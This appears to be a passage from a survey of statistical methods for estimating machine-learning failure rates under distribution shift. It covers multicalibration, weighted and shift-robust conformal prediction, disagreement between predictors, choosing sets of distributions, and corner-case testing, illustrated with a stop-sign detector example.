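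In *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate how common a category is in a population. A failure rate is one such quantity. They prove that multicalibration is enough for unbiased estimates under covariate shift, where the frequencies of inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels doesn't. Multicalibration substantially reduced bias when they used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. They advise that calibration data cover the main features on which the populations may differ.

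*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the theory by showing that, under similar conditions, the predictor remains multicalibrated to some extent on the new population. The customer can then use the predictor to compare groups of their own inputs as well as estimate the overall rate.

### Conformal guarantees under a shift

The usual conformal guarantee on a system's error rate holds only if future cases come from the same population as the calibration cases, which the statistician uses to set the margins.

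*KMM-CP* (2026) restates a theorem by Tibshirani and others that allows for one covariate shift. Each calibration case gets the weight w(x), and the margin becomes a weighted quantile of the errors, so a case that is twice as common in use as in calibration counts twice in the ranking. The ranges then contain the truth with the chosen probability under Q. The guarantee is exact if the statistician knows w, and it requires that every kind of input that occurs in use could also have occurred in calibration.

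This guarantee is still an average over Q. Weighting does not ensure a low error rate under narrower conditions (*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications*, 2026). The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a higher error rate (Pournaderi, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, 2026).

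More cautious margins give a guarantee that holds for most samples. Without a shift, the error rate exceeds its target by more than γ with probability at most e^(−2mγ²), where m is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases, 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5% requires a target of about 1.1%. Pournaderi derives a corresponding adjustment for weighted cases.

In practice, the statistician also has to estimate w. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) bounds the error rate in terms of the errors in the estimated weights and any change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For each possible threshold, the method gives a probability distribution over the error rate in use. In their experiments, the actual rate stayed close to the target on shifts where a method that ignored the shift failed.

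All these methods adjust the ranges to one new population. Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès developed conformal methods with guarantees over a stated family of shifts. Let W be the family's weight functions, none of them ever negative, and let Z be 1 when a range misses the truth and 0 otherwise. The ranges must satisfy

E_D[w(X) · Z] ≤ α · E_D[w(X)] for every w in W

Dividing by E_D[w(X)] turns the left-hand side into the error rate under a distribution proportional to w(x) · D(x). The same ranges therefore have an error rate of at most α under every shift in the family, even if nobody knows in advance which shift will occur.

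For groups that don't overlap, the statistician can do this by calibrating each group separately. If the ranges for clear images and those for poor images are each wrong at most 5% of the time, they are wrong at most 5% of the time in any mix of the two. Making W larger protects more populations but requires wider ranges or more data. If W contained every possible weighting, the guarantee would have to hold at every input, which no useful method can achieve. *HappyMap* (2023) also addresses populations that nobody has sampled yet. It extends the work of Kim and colleagues from averages to prediction and uncertainty estimates, for shifts within a chosen class.

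### When two predictors disagree

Two suppliers could offer failure predictors that are both right on every group in C and still disagree about many inputs. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert propose treating the disputed inputs as a reference class that testers can check.

Suppose predictors g₁ and g₂ differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of the inputs. These inputs fall into two parts, according to which predictor gives the higher failure probability, and at least one part contains at least ε/2 of all inputs. On that part, the predictors' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one average differs from the observed failure rate by more than ε/2, whatever that rate is.

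For example, g₁ might give images at dusk a 5% chance of a miss while g₂ gives them 25%. If the detector misses the sign in 100 of 500 such images, the failure rate is 20%, so g₁ is off by 15 percentage points and g₂ by 5. The testers can correct both and look for the next large disagreement.

Each correction lowers a predictor's mean squared error by more than (ε/2) · (ε/2)² = ε³/8. If the two predictors both start with an error of 0.1 and ε is 0.05, it takes at most 12,800 corrections until they differ by more than five percentage points on fewer than 5% of the inputs. This limit does not depend on how many features describe an input.

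Roth and Tolbert also use such disagreements against Buchholz's argument about neural networks, because equally accurate networks often make different predictions for the same cases.

The result is less helpful for rare failures. With ε at 0.05, a predictor that gives every input a 0.01% chance of failure counts as agreeing with one that gives every input a 1% chance, although the second rate is a hundred times the first. A much smaller ε would separate them but require far more data. Two predictors can also disagree completely about a rare kind of input, such as illuminated signs at dusk, because there are too few such inputs to reach the threshold for disagreement.

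A more basic limit is that the paper's definitions fix a distribution over the cases before any predictions are compared. The argument therefore concerns classes within one population and can't determine which population to use. Suppose the desert airport team's predictor gives every image a 2.9% chance of a miss and the coastal team's gives every image 11%. Sound tests on desert images would lead the teams to correct the coastal predictor to 2.9%, but equally sound tests on coastal images would lead them to correct the desert predictor to 11%.

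Better predictors would remove part of this disagreement. If both teams accounted for the weather, they would agree on 2% for clear images and 20% for poor ones, and both predictors would pass tests at either airport. The teams would still need to decide how much weight to give each kind of weather before they could state an overall rate.

### Choosing the set

Somebody has to choose the maximum distance, the groups or the collection C, and this arguably repeats the reference class problem one level up. With a failure rate of 0.01%, a supplier who allows a total variation distance of 0.001 publishes a limit of 0.11%, and one who allows 0.01 publishes 1.01%. Neither the system nor the test data determines which distance is right. A supplier who tries to avoid the choice by including every distribution must publish a limit of 100% for any deterministic system that fails on even one input.

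The reply is that a set of distributions can include the true one even when any single guess would miss it. The share of disputes that are contested will almost certainly not be exactly 16%, but it may well fall between 10% and 40%. If it does, any limit that holds over the whole interval holds for the company's actual conversations. The company can also check later whether the share stayed in the interval, and making the interval too wide only loses some precision.

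Sets also make some disagreements easier to settle. If an insurer expects 10% to 30% of disputes to be contested and the company expects 20% to 40%, both can accept the limit for 10% to 40%, which is the higher of their two limits. If each insisted on one exact mix, they would have to decide how much weight to give each view before combining their failure rates.

This reply is convincing for limits but less so for expected costs. A braking system may have to be safe under every plausible mix of weather, so its designer needs the worst case. An airline that based its annual budget on the detector's 20% miss rate in poor weather would plan for nearly twice as many misses as occur at the coastal airport. The airline needs an estimate of the actual mix of weather, even an uncertain one.

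Choosing the set also requires evidence, because the set allows for some error in a forecast but still depends on one. A company that has seen the share of contested disputes vary between 12% and 25% over five years has some reason to plan for 10% to 40%, but a price rise could make even that interval too narrow.

### Rates by condition and tests of corner cases

Reporting a separate failure rate for each condition lets customers choose the reference class. They can weight the rates by their own mix of conditions, find the worst overall rate across several mixes, or multiply each rate by the loss a failure would cause under that condition.

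The disadvantage is that this requires many tests. Four kinds of weather, three times of day and five types of sign make 60 combinations. If nothing fails, 300 tests are enough to bound the failure probability for any one combination at about 1%, so testing all 60 takes 18,000 tests. Reporting weather, time and sign type in separate tables takes fewer tests but doesn't show how the conditions interact.

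Some researchers wanted to move further away from averages. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argued in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that machine learning tests usually treat all examples, contexts and errors as equally important. A test of a stop sign detector, for example, doesn't account for whether pedestrians are in the image. A system with 99% accuracy may still have severe faults in the remaining 1%.

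Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommended borrowing from software engineering, where developers write separate tests for particular ways a program might go wrong. Testers of learned systems would design cases for rare but serious situations, rank them by severity, test the system together with other software, and publish the results. The researchers observed that most model cards at the time, the short documents developers publish about a model, reported mainly ordinary test scores and sometimes separate results for groups of people.

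Later work adopted parts of this approach but still used distributions. OpenAI has tested its models on both challenging prompts and representative conversations, and Zhao sees a role for both kinds of test.

Tests of corner cases are useful even when nobody knows how often the cases occur, though they can't replace failure rates. If tests show that the detector always misses a sign partly covered by a parked truck, the airport can forbid trucks to park in front of it, even though the tests don't provide an estimate of next year's misses.
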